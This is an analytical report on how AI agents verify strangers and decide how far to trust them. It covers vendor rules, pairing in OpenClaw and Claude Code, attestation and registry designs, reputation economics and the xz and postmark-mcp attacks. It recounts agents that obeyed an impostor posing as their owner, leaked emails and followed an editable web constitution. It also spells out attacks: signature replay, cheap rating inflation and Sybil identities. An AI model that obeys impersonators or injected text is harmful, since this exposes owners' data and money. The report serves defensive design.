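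OpenAI's rules don't allow the model to write political messages aimed at a particular person's weak points. In one example, a user says he is a 41-year-old father of two, which the model can't check, and asks it to change his mind about a candidate. OpenAI wants the model to offer general arguments instead of personal ones, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The model doesn't have to decide whether the user is telling the truth if its answer would be acceptable either way. An agent can use the same method with strangers, for example by telling anyone who asks when its owner's shop is open but not giving out the owner's email.

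OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly have to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. The new version lists manipulation by third parties as a separate kind of risk. It also bars the model from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task or acting indirectly.

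Another change lets users explicitly override the rule that the model should control side effects, such as deleting files or spending money, which they could not do before. Mowshowitz regrets this change, but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Either way, the change makes it more important to know who the user is.

The revision also adds guidance on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Understanding what people want is different from establishing who they are. A good memory of Chris's preferences would not have helped Ash, and might have hurt if it had made the impostor's requests look more familiar.

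### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude to treat instructions in emails, documents and tool results as information rather than commands, and to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's approach to this subject has much in common with Anthropic's, although Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character. The constitution describes Claude in terms normally used for people, such as "virtue" and "wisdom".

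An approach based on judgement can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but it can also give different answers to the same question. Doug and Mira ran on the same Claude model and had the same owner, yet one refused to move Shapira's file and the other moved it. Their earlier conversations may explain the difference, since Mira said it had given more weight to the research context. But an owner who wants to know what a stranger can do needs a more predictable answer. Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

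### Where the guidance stops

OpenAI and Anthropic did not write their guidance for Kimi K2.5, the model behind Ash and Jarvis, so the owner impersonation and the leaked emails are not evidence that their own models would violate it. Comparing these failures with the guidance still shows which ones it would have prevented if a model had followed it perfectly.

Ash stored a constitution as a link to a web page. Ash's owner had not given the text any authority, and its author could change it at any time. OpenAI's rule of treating such text as information, not as instructions, would have helped.

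OpenAI's ranking would have done much less against the false Chris, because it depends on labels that mark each message as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. The application attaches these labels, not the model. If an application labels every Discord message as coming from the user, the model will treat a stranger's message as having the user's authority. Even a model that followed the ranking perfectly would obey the stranger, within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. The document notes that a model can't tell whether there is a user separate from the developer, or how the messages it receives relate to what that person does or sees.

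Models also fall short of their guidance. OpenAI measured how consistently its models follow the Model Spec as a whole, and found rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover everything from tone to safety, so the rate for requests from strangers could be higher or lower. An attacker can choose the cases in which a model is most likely to fail, and reword a request after each refusal, as the researcher with the holidays did.

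An application can avoid some of this by checking the sender's ID before it labels a message, and by giving the user's label only to accounts the owner has approved. The model would still have to judge what a stranger's request means and whether it is harmless, but it wouldn't have to guess from a name whether the stranger is its owner.

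## How should an AI agent admit a new counterparty?

An agent should keep a stranger's message away from its language model until its owner or its software has checked the sender. It should then give the sender only the rights the sender needs. Assistants in use today mostly leave the check to their owners. An agent that deals with hundreds of companies can't ask its owner every time, but most systems that could check senders without the owner are still designs or prototypes.

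### Pairing in OpenClaw

Suppose Bob wants to use Ana's OpenClaw assistant and writes to it on Telegram. OpenClaw's *Pairing* describes what happens by default:

1. OpenClaw looks for Bob's Telegram ID among the approved senders. It doesn't find the ID, so it doesn't process his message.
2. It replies with an eight-character code in capitals, which leaves out 0, O, 1 and I because people confuse them. Bob gets a code about once an hour at most, however often he writes.
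3. His request waits for an hour and then expires. Each of the assistant's chat accounts can have three requests waiting, and OpenClaw ignores any more.
4. Ana approves the request, either by clicking a button in a browser panel that shows the sender's ID and other details, or by typing the code at the command line.
5. OpenClaw stores Bob's ID in a database file on Ana's machine (`~/.openclaw/state/openclaw.sqlite`), under that chat service and account. The approval covers direct messages but not group chats.

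The stored ID works as a pin, with Telegram vouching that later messages come from the same account.

The code proves little by itself, because OpenClaw sends one to anybody who writes. It becomes useful if Bob reads it to Ana over the phone and she recognises his voice. She then knows that Bob can read the messages of the account asking for access. If the code instead arrives in an email signed "Bob", it shows only that the writer of the email can see the code, and an impostor who made the request could send that email.

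Ana can also approve a request in the browser panel without hearing a code from anyone. Suppose she has told Bob to write to the assistant this afternoon, and a stranger who knows this writes first, using Bob's name. Ana sees a request she was expecting, with a long ID number she has never seen before. The cap can make this worse, because a stranger with three accounts can take all three places. The real Bob then gets no code, and every "Bob" on the list is false. But the cap also stops a stranger from flooding Ana with requests, since she gets at most 72 a day if she lets them all expire.

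A mistaken approval does the most harm when it is the first. If the assistant has no command owner yet, approving someone at the command line also makes that person the owner, who can change the configuration and approve commands. This follows the pattern of Stajano and Anderson's duckling, and it is convenient because the first person to write is normally Ana. The browser panel makes ownership a separate choice, and the setup program lets Ana enter her ID before anyone writes.

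Once approved, Bob also joins the conversation in which Ana has been giving her own instructions, which she may not expect. This happens because all direct messages share one session by default, according to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*. The `dmScope` setting can give each sender a separate session, but OpenClaw still recommends separate installations for people who might attack one another.

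Admitting only Bob doesn't make everything he sends safe. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* points out that an email, web page or attachment can contain an attacker's instructions even if only the owner can message the assistant.

OpenClaw is stricter with devices, such as a phone that Ana connects to her assistant. If a device retries with a different key or asks for different rights while its request is waiting, OpenClaw replaces that request with a new one, so Ana can't approve one set of details and admit another. Cursor's users did that when an attacker changed a command they had already approved.

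### Pairing in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can receive messages from Telegram, Discord and iMessage through a feature still in research preview. Anthropic's *Push events into a running session with channels* describes the same exchange of codes for Telegram and Discord, except that the user approves the code inside the running session. The instructions then tell the user to switch to an allowlist, so that the program silently drops messages from anyone not on it.

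So pairing is a short stage of the setup, whereas OpenClaw leaves it on by default. After the switch, strangers can't fill a queue with requests that Ana might approve by mistake. But an honest newcomer gets no reply and has to reach her some other way.

With iMessage, only Ana's own messages get through by default. She can add other people by phone number or email address, or turn on pairing codes too. If she leaves pairing off, strangers can't ask to join, but she has to have the right number. A wrong address book entry let Jeffrey Goldberg into the Signal group.

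Two of Anthropic's rules would help any agent that keeps an allowlist. First, only a command typed in the terminal can change who has access, as Anthropic's *iMessage* explains. If the model could edit the list, an attacker might persuade it to grant them access. Second, the agent should check the sender's ID rather than the chat room's. Anthropic warns developers that approving a room would let anyone in it send text to Claude.

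Some channels also forward Claude's requests for permission, for example to run a command, so that Ana can answer from her phone. Each request has a five-letter code, and Claude Code accepts only an answer that includes it. The code ties the answer to one request but doesn't identify who sent it. Anyone on the allowlist can approve requests, so letting Bob chat with the agent through such a channel also lets him authorise commands on Ana's machine. OpenClaw separates permission to chat from permission to approve commands once an owner exists, which is the better default for anyone who wants to admit a second person.

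### Mutual attestation between agents

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes mutual attestation, in which two agents that meet can each demand proof from the other without involving a person. Every agent has an identity card, signed by a registry, that contains its identifier, its public key and the maximum permissions it can ever have. The card also ties the agent to its developer, code, operator and the setting it runs in. A separate program, the kernel, holds the private key and signs on the agent's behalf, so that someone who hijacks the language model can't copy the key.

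Suppose Ana's agent contacts a supplier's agent:

1. **Credentials.** Ana's kernel fetches both cards and checks the registry's signature, the expiry dates, and whether anyone has revoked either card.
2. **Challenge.** It creates a random 32-byte number that is valid for 60 seconds, signs it, and sends the number and signature to the supplier's kernel.
3. **Signature.** The supplier's kernel verifies the signature with the key on Ana's agent's card. It then creates and signs a random number of its own and sends that back.
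4. **Check of the reply.** Ana's kernel verifies the reply with the key on the supplier's agent's card.
5. **Permissions.** The session can include only what both cards allow, and the supplier's own policy can narrow this further:
   S_session = S_policy ∩ S_Ana ∩ S_supplier.
6. **Session token.** Each kernel issues a temporary pass with these permissions and an expiry time.

The exchange as described has a gap because each side signs its own number instead of the other side's. Suppose Mallory opened a session with the supplier's agent and kept the signed number it returned. She can later pose as the supplier and answer Ana's challenge with that old reply. The signature is genuine, and Ana's kernel has never seen the number before. In a direct exchange, the kernel also can't tell when the supplier's number was made, so replay is possible even though Zou and colleagues write that single-use,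 expiring numbers rule it out. The usual fix is for the supplier's agent to sign Ana's number, as AgentDID requires, along with the names of both parties.

The session's shared secret has a similar weakness. The kernels compute it by hashing the two numbers and the two signatures, all of which were just sent over the network, so an eavesdropper can compute it too unless another layer encrypts the exchange.

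The permissions rule also works badly for some pairs of agents. If Ana's agent may place orders and pay, and the supplier's agent may quote prices and send invoices, their cards share no permissions, so the session allows no actions. The rule makes more sense when both agents do the same kind of work.

These may be simplifications that a full specification would correct. The paper presents a design and leaves formal verification, performance measurements and attack tests to later work. It also assumes that the registry is honest, and anyone who stole the registry's signing key could issue a card in any agent's name.

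### Registries that introduce agents

Attestation requires Ana's agent to know which supplier it wants. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, September 2026) covers the earlier step of finding one. Its design is modelled on the domain name system and divides the work among three kinds of organisation. Registries enrol agents, a root keeps the list of trusted registries, and resolvers copy the registries' records and answer searches.

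To enrol, the supplier's agent creates a key pair and sends a registry the public key, its web address and a description of what it can do. The registry tells the applicant to publish a particular value in the DNS records of the supplier's domain, which only someone who controls those records can do. If the value appears, the registry adds its own ending to the supplier's domain, so that abc.com becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. It then issues certificates, enters the registration in a transparency log and publishes the agent's details.

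Ana's agent can now ask a resolver who sells bolts. The resolver leaves out expired and revoked agents and returns the rest with their evidence, which Ana's agent can check at three levels:

| Level | What Ana's agent checks |
|---|---|
| Basic | The certificates, over an encrypted connection on which both agents prove they hold their keys |
| Enhanced | Also the log, for a record of the registration and certificate |
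| Advanced | Also signed DNS records, which tie the domain to the certificate's key |

Zhang and colleagues built a prototype called ATI (Nguyen and Husain gave the same name to a different system) and tested registration and discovery on an Alibaba Cloud agent platform. Registration took 58 milliseconds on average and a search took 25. The prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations or 29,000 searches a second. These tests show that it is fast enough, but not how well it keeps impostors out, because the researchers didn't report any attempts to attack it.

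An impostor can still buy a domain that resembles the supplier's, pass the DNS check because it controls that domain, and receive a genuine registration. The log will record it correctly, just as Signal's log records a correct key for a fake support account. Ana's agent therefore still has to know which domain belongs to her supplier. The researchers warn that even a correctly registered agent can misuse tools or produce unsafe output.

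### Who sent it, what the owner allowed, and what limits apply

An agent can be exactly who it says it is and still have no right to do what it asks. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, separates the checks that a public service or company should make before it acts on an agent's request:

- **Who sent this?** The service verifies the signature of the company that runs the agent.
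- **What did the person allow?** The service checks that the permission covers this exact action and that it hasn't expired or been cancelled.
- **What are the service's own limits?** The service applies spending caps and a list of allowed actions, and asks the person again before anything unusual or irreversible.

If all three checks pass, the service acts and sends the person a receipt so they can challenge what the agent did in their name. If any check fails, the service refuses and gives a reason.

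The limits matter most because they don't depend on the agent's signature or permission. Loosemore expects many agents to work inside a customer's ordinary browser or app session, where the service can't tell the software from the customer. Such an agent presents no signature or permission, but a spending cap still limits what it can spend. The cap also limits a hijacked agent whose signature and permission are both valid.

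One way to check an agent's permission is with a delegation credential, a signed statement of what its owner has allowed it to do and until when. For example, a supplier might sign a credential allowing the agent that holds a certain key to send invoices of up to €10,000 until 31 March. Ana's agent would check the supplier's signature, the date and the amount, and make the other agent prove that it holds the key.

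An agent may pass part of its job to another agent. In InterSAGE, the second agent's credential can't allow more than the first one's or last longer, and revoking the first also revokes the second. If the first agent can send invoices for up to €10,000, it could give a helper a limit of €2,000 but not €20,000. The rule applies to each credential separately, so five helpers with limits of €10,000 each could together send invoices for €50,000. Somebody therefore also has to keep a running total.

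Zou and colleagues compare several other designs. One of them, AIP, adds another set of rules to a token each time one agent delegates to another, and every recipient evaluates those rules. Other researchers have extended OAuth, the system behind "sign in with" buttons, with credentials for agents and permissions written in ordinary language. Writing these permissions may be harder than signing them cryptographically. Loosemore says the genuinely new problem is turning a person's instruction into limits that another organisation can check. Early schemes for payments suggest this can work for purchases, but he doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing.

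### The state of the standards

No common standard yet covers all of this. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency, consists largely of open questions, including which facts belong in an agent's identity, whether these should stay fixed or vary with the task, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. NIST took comments until 2 April. The paper contributes to a wider initiative that, according to ExecutiveGov, also supports industry-led standards and open-source protocols.

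NIST has since started a series of posts on agent identity. In *Back to the Future*, published in August, Fisher (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The guidelines cover online services in general, but Moltbook showed that stolen tokens are just as dangerous when agents are involved.

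The signatures that identify a bot's operator to websites were still an IETF draft in September, not a standard. Zou and colleagues mention another IETF draft, HDP, for recording which human authorised an agent's action. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, has published a paper that lists what existing systems lack for agents and surveys possible extensions. Zou and colleagues consider OIDC-A the most concrete of these extensions. It defines standard fields for an agent's identity and chain of delegation.

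A company that needs to admit agents now will probably have to build on its existing sign-in system, as Loosemore recommends, and be ready to change the format of its credentials later.

### When an agent contacts a person

People also have to decide whether to trust an agent that writes to them on behalf of a bank or a tax office. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required agents to tell people they are AI, according to Forkast's *What Is Agent Compliance*, but that disclosure doesn't identify whom the agent represents.

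The UK Government Digital Service's *How might AI agents be found and identified?* explores putting a code, perhaps with the Crown logo, on letters, screens and lamp posts, which people would scan to open an official agent. The advantage is that the person starts the conversation. But anyone can copy a logo or stick a false code over the real one. The phone should therefore show the web address before opening it, and the person has to know what the right address looks like.

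If the agent writes first, the person can verify it through an independent channel. For example, the agent could give a reference number, and the person could close the chat, sign in to the organisation's website at an address they already know, and look for the same number there. An impostor can invent a number but can't make it appear in the person's account. The website should also state what the agent may agree to, since a genuine agent may have no authority to offer a refund. The person should never have to give the agent a code, because the fake Signal support accounts succeeded by getting people to do that.

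### The privacy cost of asking everyone

An agent that demands full identification from every counterparty collects information it mostly doesn't need. InterSAGE gives the responding agent the requester's whole card, including who operates the requester and details of where it runs. If each side also checks the other's card with the registry at every meeting, the registry can learn who deals with whom. Zou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let an agent show it holds a permission without revealing anything else.

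Credentials can also reveal business secrets. If Ana's agent shows a seller that it may spend up to €10,000, the seller learns the most the agent can pay. The agent would do better to prove only that the agreed price is within its limit.

Loosemore recommends finding out no more about the person than the task requires. An agent that tells people when a shop opens doesn't need to identify them. For a returning customer, a key used only with that shop is often enough. The shop can pin the key and recognise the customer next time, but two shops can't compare keys to discover that they share a customer. But someone the shop has banned can return with a new key, so the shop has to limit what any newcomer can do.

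### A supplier asks to change its bank details

Ana's company has bought bolts from Marlow Fasteners by phone and email for two years. Her records list Marlow's bank account, web domain and accounts department's phone number. An €18,400 invoice is due today. This morning an unfamiliar agent claiming to represent Marlow writes to Ana's agent and asks it to pay the money into a new account.

This case is invented. The last column of the table shows which parts the sources propose and which are the author's synthesis. Nobody has tested that synthesis as a complete procedure.

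| What happens | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's software keeps the message from the model. It stores the sender's key, address, claimed name and time of arrival. | Recorded | OpenClaw for holding the message; the list of details is synthesis |
| The sender signs a fresh number from Ana's agent. A registry links the key to a domain, which matches the one in Ana's records. | Recorded, with the key as a provisional pin | Zhang and colleagues for the registry; signing Ana's number and comparing the domain are synthesis |
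| Ana approves the sender for messages about orders and invoices, but not for changes to her records. | Goes to a human | OpenClaw for approval by the owner; the narrow rights are synthesis |
| The model reads the message and identifies a request to change bank details. The sender's credential covers only quotes and invoices. | Refused, with a reason | Loosemore |
| The software holds the payment and alerts Ana. No incoming message can alter a stored bank account. | Refused and goes to a human | Loosemore for asking a person again; the lock on bank details is synthesis, modelled on Anthropic's rule for allowlists |
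| Ana calls the number in her own records and ignores any number in the message. | Goes to a human | Synthesis |
| If Marlow confirms the change, Ana enters the new account herself. If Marlow denies it, she suspends the sender's access. | Recorded, with the name of the person she spoke to | Synthesis |

The sender passed the identity check, so it is probably Marlow's agent. But an attacker may have hijacked it, or a dishonest employee may be instructing it. This time, the problem was visible because the credential didn't cover bank details. Ana should still make the call when a credential does cover them, because an intruder who controls Marlow's systems might be able to issue one.

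Holding the payment costs little. If Marlow charges 8% a year on late payments, a day's delay on €18,400 costs about €4, and Ana's time adds €10. For a total of about €14, the check is worth making if the chance of losing the whole sum to fraud is above about 1 in 1,300. The risk is surely higher than that when an unfamiliar agent asks to redirect a payment on the day it is due.

Ana's agent can also send a receipt for the refused request to the email address it already has for Marlow's accounts department. Loosemore proposes receipts for completed actions, and extending them to refused requests is another of this report's own suggestions. If Marlow never asked for the change, the receipt may be its first sign that somebody is misusing its agent.

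## How much should be risked on a newcomer?

An agent should risk no more on a newcomer than the newcomer would lose by cheating. A verified key lets Ana's agent recognise a cheat who returns with the same key, but it is no evidence of how its holder will behave. If a cheat can get a new identity for free, no stake is safe, and the agent needs more than a key before it pays in advance.

### Why honest newcomers pay for the cheats

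*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells the story of a woman who invented an illness to win sympathy in an online support group for eating disorders. The members found out and drove her away. She then joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which also banished her, and after that a third group.

In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the full record of any name, but a player can take a new name for free and then looks exactly like a newcomer.

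When names are permanent, players can keep each other honest by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. If new names are free, a cheat can collect the payoff of 2 and then change name to avoid punishment. Players could threaten to stop cooperating with everyone after a single offence, but then one malicious player or one accidental error would end cooperation for the whole group.

In a sturdier arrangement, newcomers "pay their dues" by putting up with established players who sometimes cheat them. If 10% of players leave each round (α = 0.1), newcomers must be cheated in about 58% of their meetings with established players for a player to lose as much by taking a new name as it gains by cheating. The average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where mistakes happen, no other arrangement does noticeably better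 as long as names are free.

In practice, dues are usually milder. An eBay seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to a known buyer immediately. When strangers traded playing cards online, the one without a reputation had to send first.

### A limit on the stake

The same reasoning gives a rough limit for Ana's agent. Suppose a supplier earns v per round by dealing honestly with the agent, and values each round at d times the one before. The supplier can gain an extra s in any round by cheating, for example by keeping an advance payment. If it does, Ana's agent notices at once and never deals with that identity again.

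If the supplier can't return, it gives up v in every later round, which is worth d·v + d²·v + … today. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

s ≤ d·v/(1 − d).

If the supplier can return in the next round under a new identity at cost f, it keeps the later business and loses only the fee. The condition becomes

s ≤ d·f.

With d = 0.9 and v = 10, the limits are:

| Can the cheat return? | Largest safe s |
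|---|---|
| No | 90 |
| Yes, at a cost of 5 | 4.5 |
| Yes, for free | 0 |

(If f is above 100, the value of all the future business, returning isn't worth it and the limit stays at 90.) Friedman and Resnick's dues exactly satisfy the second condition. In their model, a player gains 1 by cheating, and d is 0.9 because 10% of players leave each round, so a new name has to cost 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which is the amount of the dues.

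These limits assume that Ana's agent always detects cheating immediately. If it notices only half of all cheating, the limits halve. Delay can reduce them further. If the agent takes ten rounds to notice and the supplier cheats in every one of them, the limit without return falls from 90 to v·d¹⁰/(1 − d¹⁰), or about 5.4.

The supplier must also care about future business. A supplier about to close has no later rounds to lose, and a saboteur may not want money. Finally, s measures only the cheat's gain, which can be much less than Ana's loss. A stolen drawing might sell for €100 but cost her company €50,000. Her agent therefore needs a second limit, based on how much she can afford to lose.

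### One attacker with many identities

A cheat can also use many identities at once. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) gave this tactic its name and showed how hard it is to prevent without a trusted authority that checks identities.

A system could require each newcomer to prove that it has its own computer by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of processing. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest device, so an attacker with 1,000 times that device's power can pass as 1,000 newcomers. If the tests happen at different times, the same machine can pass any number of them. Vouching doesn't stop one attacker from posing as many newcomers either. If any three accepted members can admit a newcomer, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can admit as many more as it likes.

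Limiting the amount at risk with each newcomer is not enough, because Ana may misjudge the cost of a false identity. Suppose she thinks it costs 5 and sets the limit at 4.5. An attacker who creates 10,000 false suppliers and takes 4.5 through each one would then lose 5,000. But if an identity really costs 4, the attacker makes 5,000. A cap on the total her agent has at risk with all newcomers would limit her losses from such a mistake.

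A cap on each payment can still leave a large total at risk. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) gives a sample authorisation for a shopping agent that allows up to 250,000 USDC (a currency tied to the dollar) per transaction and 20 transactions per hour. Taken literally, those limits allow the agent to spend $5 million in an hour.

### Starting small

People who hire a new plumber often start them on a small job. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) analyses partnerships in which neither side knows whether the other is inclined to cooperate or betray. In the best equilibria, the stakes generally start low and grow, and partners quickly reveal which type they are. This lets trustworthy partners cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are at first. *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) studies a version closer to Ana's position, where one side sets the size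 of each project and the other decides whether to betray.

The first job can also be too small. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, had groups of 22 people play two rounds of a cooperation game with changing partners. Pairs earned most when about a third of the total stake was in the first round. With much less than that, cooperating in the first round cost so little that the partner learned almost nothing from it. Players who could propose the split themselves moved towards the same proportion, and earned more from it than players to whom the experimenters had assigned it. These were people in a laboratory playing for modest sums, so the one-third figure is no guide to dealing with professional fraudsters. But a small first job can be just as uninformative with them, because a swindler who wants €10,000 will deliver €20 worth of bolts to get it.

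A slow start also raises the cost of a new identity. Suppose the first three rounds with any newcomer are too small to earn the supplier anything. A cheat who returns under a new identity then forgoes 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1, and the limit for later rounds rises to 0.9 × 27.1, or about 24. Every honest newcomer forgoes the same amount, which Friedman and Resnick count against slow starts because the lost business benefits nobody, while dues go to another player. But dues deter only those who respond to incentives, and a small first order also limits the damage from those who don't.

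### Attackers who wait

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch to xz, a compression program found on many Linux systems. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces what followed:

1. From April 2022, several people complained about slow progress and urged the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand the project over. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project and mentioned long-term mental health problems. Many of the complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes.
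2. By December 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a first release.
3. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor. On several versions of Linux, it let the attacker run commands through the SSH server without logging in.
4. In March 2024 the developer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor and raised the alarm. It had already reached test versions of Debian and Fedora.

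Jia Tan did almost 28 months of useful work before the attack, so replacing this identity would have taken a lot of work. But secret access to a large share of the world's servers was probably worth far more to the attacker than keeping the identity. Jia Tan's good record was therefore not enough reason to let one contributor prepare releases alone, though it justified accepting patches that someone else reviewed.

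That gain would have been lower if distributions had built the program from its public source code, because the script that installed the backdoor was only in the release package.

The theft of emails through postmark-mcp, a tool that lets AI assistants send email, looks like a similar betrayal, but it came after only two days of good behaviour. Koi, the security firm that found the theft, describes 15 versions that worked flawlessly before the next one secretly copied every message to the developer, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. The Hacker News (2025), however, dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September.

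The developer hardly needed patience. The package copied the name and code of a genuine library from the email company Postmark, and its publisher had 31 other packages. A rule that counted clean versions would have let it through, while a rule that required three months would have kept it out. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, so the thefts could have gone on for eight days. Each email was a small stake, but there was no limit on how many the tool could copy. (Koi's figure of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is a guess, based on 300 organisations still using the tool. The package had 1,643 downloads in all.)

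Waiting periods will probably work less well against automated attackers. Suppose Ana's agent requires 100 days of good behaviour before it trusts a counterparty with €500. A swindler with one identity can steal €500 every 100 days. A program that runs 1,000 identities at once also waits 100 days, and can then steal €500,000 from agents with the same rule. If computing costs three cents a day for each identity, the wait costs €3 per identity, which each may earn back through small honest jobs in the meantime. The same wait is much harder for an honest newcomer with a single business and rent to pay.

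### Raising the cost of cheating or lowering the gain

A good safeguard is much harder on a cheat than on an honest newcomer. Waiting periods do badly by this measure, and the common alternatives vary in how well they do.

| Safeguard | Effect on the limit | Cost to honest newcomers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Raises f | Everyone pays, and poorer newcomers may stay away | Rich cheats can afford it |
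| Deposit | Raises f, because a cheat forfeits it | Money tied up until they leave | Someone has to judge disputes |
| Escrow | Lowers s, because a third party holds the payment until delivery | Fees and later payment | The third party must be honest |
| Reversible actions | Lower s | A wait before a payment is final | Nobody can take back a leaked secret |
| Reputation score | Raises f, because a new identity has no score | Few customers at first | False ratings |
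| Proof of a unique human | Stops a banned person from returning | An identity check and some loss of privacy | People can lend or sell their proof |

Deposits can raise the limit substantially at little cost to honest suppliers. If the supplier in the earlier example also leaves a deposit of 50, which it forfeits in the round after it cheats, the limit rises from 4.5 to 0.9 × (5 + 50) = 49.5. At 8% interest, leaving a €50 deposit for a year costs an honest supplier €4. Friedman and Resnick object that deposits, unlike a plain entry fee, require a central authority to decide who has cheated. If forfeited deposits go to the victim, Ana also has a reason to make false accusations.

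Ana could pay only after delivery, but then the supplier risks not being paid. Dividing the order limits the risk to both sides. Suppose an unknown supplier wants half of a €2,000 order in advance, and Ana estimates that a new identity would cost it €50. The limit is about €45, so her agent should refuse to advance €1,000. It could offer escrow instead, or ask for 50 deliveries worth €40 each. That many deliveries would be impractical for bolts, but an agent that buys data or computing time can easily pay in small instalments.

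Proof of a unique human could raise the limit most, from d·f towards d·v/(1 − d). Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which give each person one pseudonym per marketplace. A trusted intermediary checks who the person is and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, using a blind signature. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter. The marketplace can ban the pseudonym for good without learning the person's name, and the intermediary doesn't learn which pseudonym belongs to whom.

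One person can run thousands of AI agents, so a marketplace would have to apply its bans and spending limits to the person's pseudonym rather than to each agent. If people rent out their pseudonyms, f falls to the rental price. A permanent ban also makes a mistaken accusation much more serious.

### A reputation system that costs pennies to fool

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for AI agents, went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. It provides a public register of agents and another of ratings, so that an agent can look up a stranger before paying it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all ERC-8004 records on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May, and found more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings.

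Any account can rate an agent except its owner or operator, but the owner can get around this by opening another account. Raters don't have to show that they ever dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain included no such evidence.

The register's built-in summary is a plain average, which is easy to move. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of top ratings of 100 needed to raise the average to a threshold t is

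k = n(t − m)/(100 − t),

rounded up. Four ratings that average 80 need another four to reach 90. For the median agent on each blockchain, a single top rating was enough to reach 90, at a median cost between $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum. The register also accepts numbers far outside the 0–100 scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought it down to zero.

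If Ana's agent trusted any score above 90, a banned supplier could typically return with a new identity and a good score for a few cents plus the cost of registering. Under the rule s ≤ d·f, that score would justify a stake of at most about that amount.

Xiong and colleagues also flagged 73.5% of raters on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as probable Sybils, because their accounts traced back to a common source of funds. This evidence is weaker, since a company might pay the start-up costs of many honest users. But without the flagged ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings. The study didn't establish whether anyone lost money by relying on a false score.

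The standard's designers warn against averaging all ratings and expect other services to filter out bad raters. Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist. They recommend using medians, requiring proof of payment, and making raters put up a stake that they lose if a rating proves false. Proof of payment alone would not stop an attacker who pays their own agent and keeps the money.

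### Capping what a whole group can take

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a system in which such payments gain an attacker nothing. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to agents it has dealt with. Ana's agent can pay an unfamiliar supplier only if a chain of trust connects them and every link has enough unused trust to cover the payment. The payment reserves that amount on each link. If Ana's agent reports good service, the system releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from her agent to the supplier, with trust equal to the amount paid. If it reports fraud, the system permanently removes the reserved trust.

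Suppose honest agents have extended trust worth 20 in total to a fraudulent group. They can never have more than 20 at risk with the group at one time, however many identities it creates and however much its members trust and pay each other. In simulations with 10,000 false identities, the exposure stayed at the cap, while two rating-based rules allowed 10,000 times as much. This was bound to happen if the code worked, because the simulated attackers only added identities.

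A newcomer who knows nobody can buy a first link by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives. An attacker who buys trust worth €100 and steals €100 therefore gains nothing. An honest newcomer pays the same €100, which is a much heavier burden than a refundable deposit.

The system would also block many payments by honest agents. It allowed at most half of the sampled payments in a network of 1,055 agents built from real Ethereum transactions, though it allowed nearly all of them in denser artificial networks. Approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, which is too much for very small purchases.

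The cap limits losses at any one moment, but not total losses over time. Every honest sale earns a supplier more trust, so an attacker as patient as Jia Tan can raise the cap before committing fraud. If buyers don't notice the fraud before the reporting deadline, the system releases the reserved trust and the attacker can use it again.

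## How can an agent notice that a known counterparty has been impersonated?

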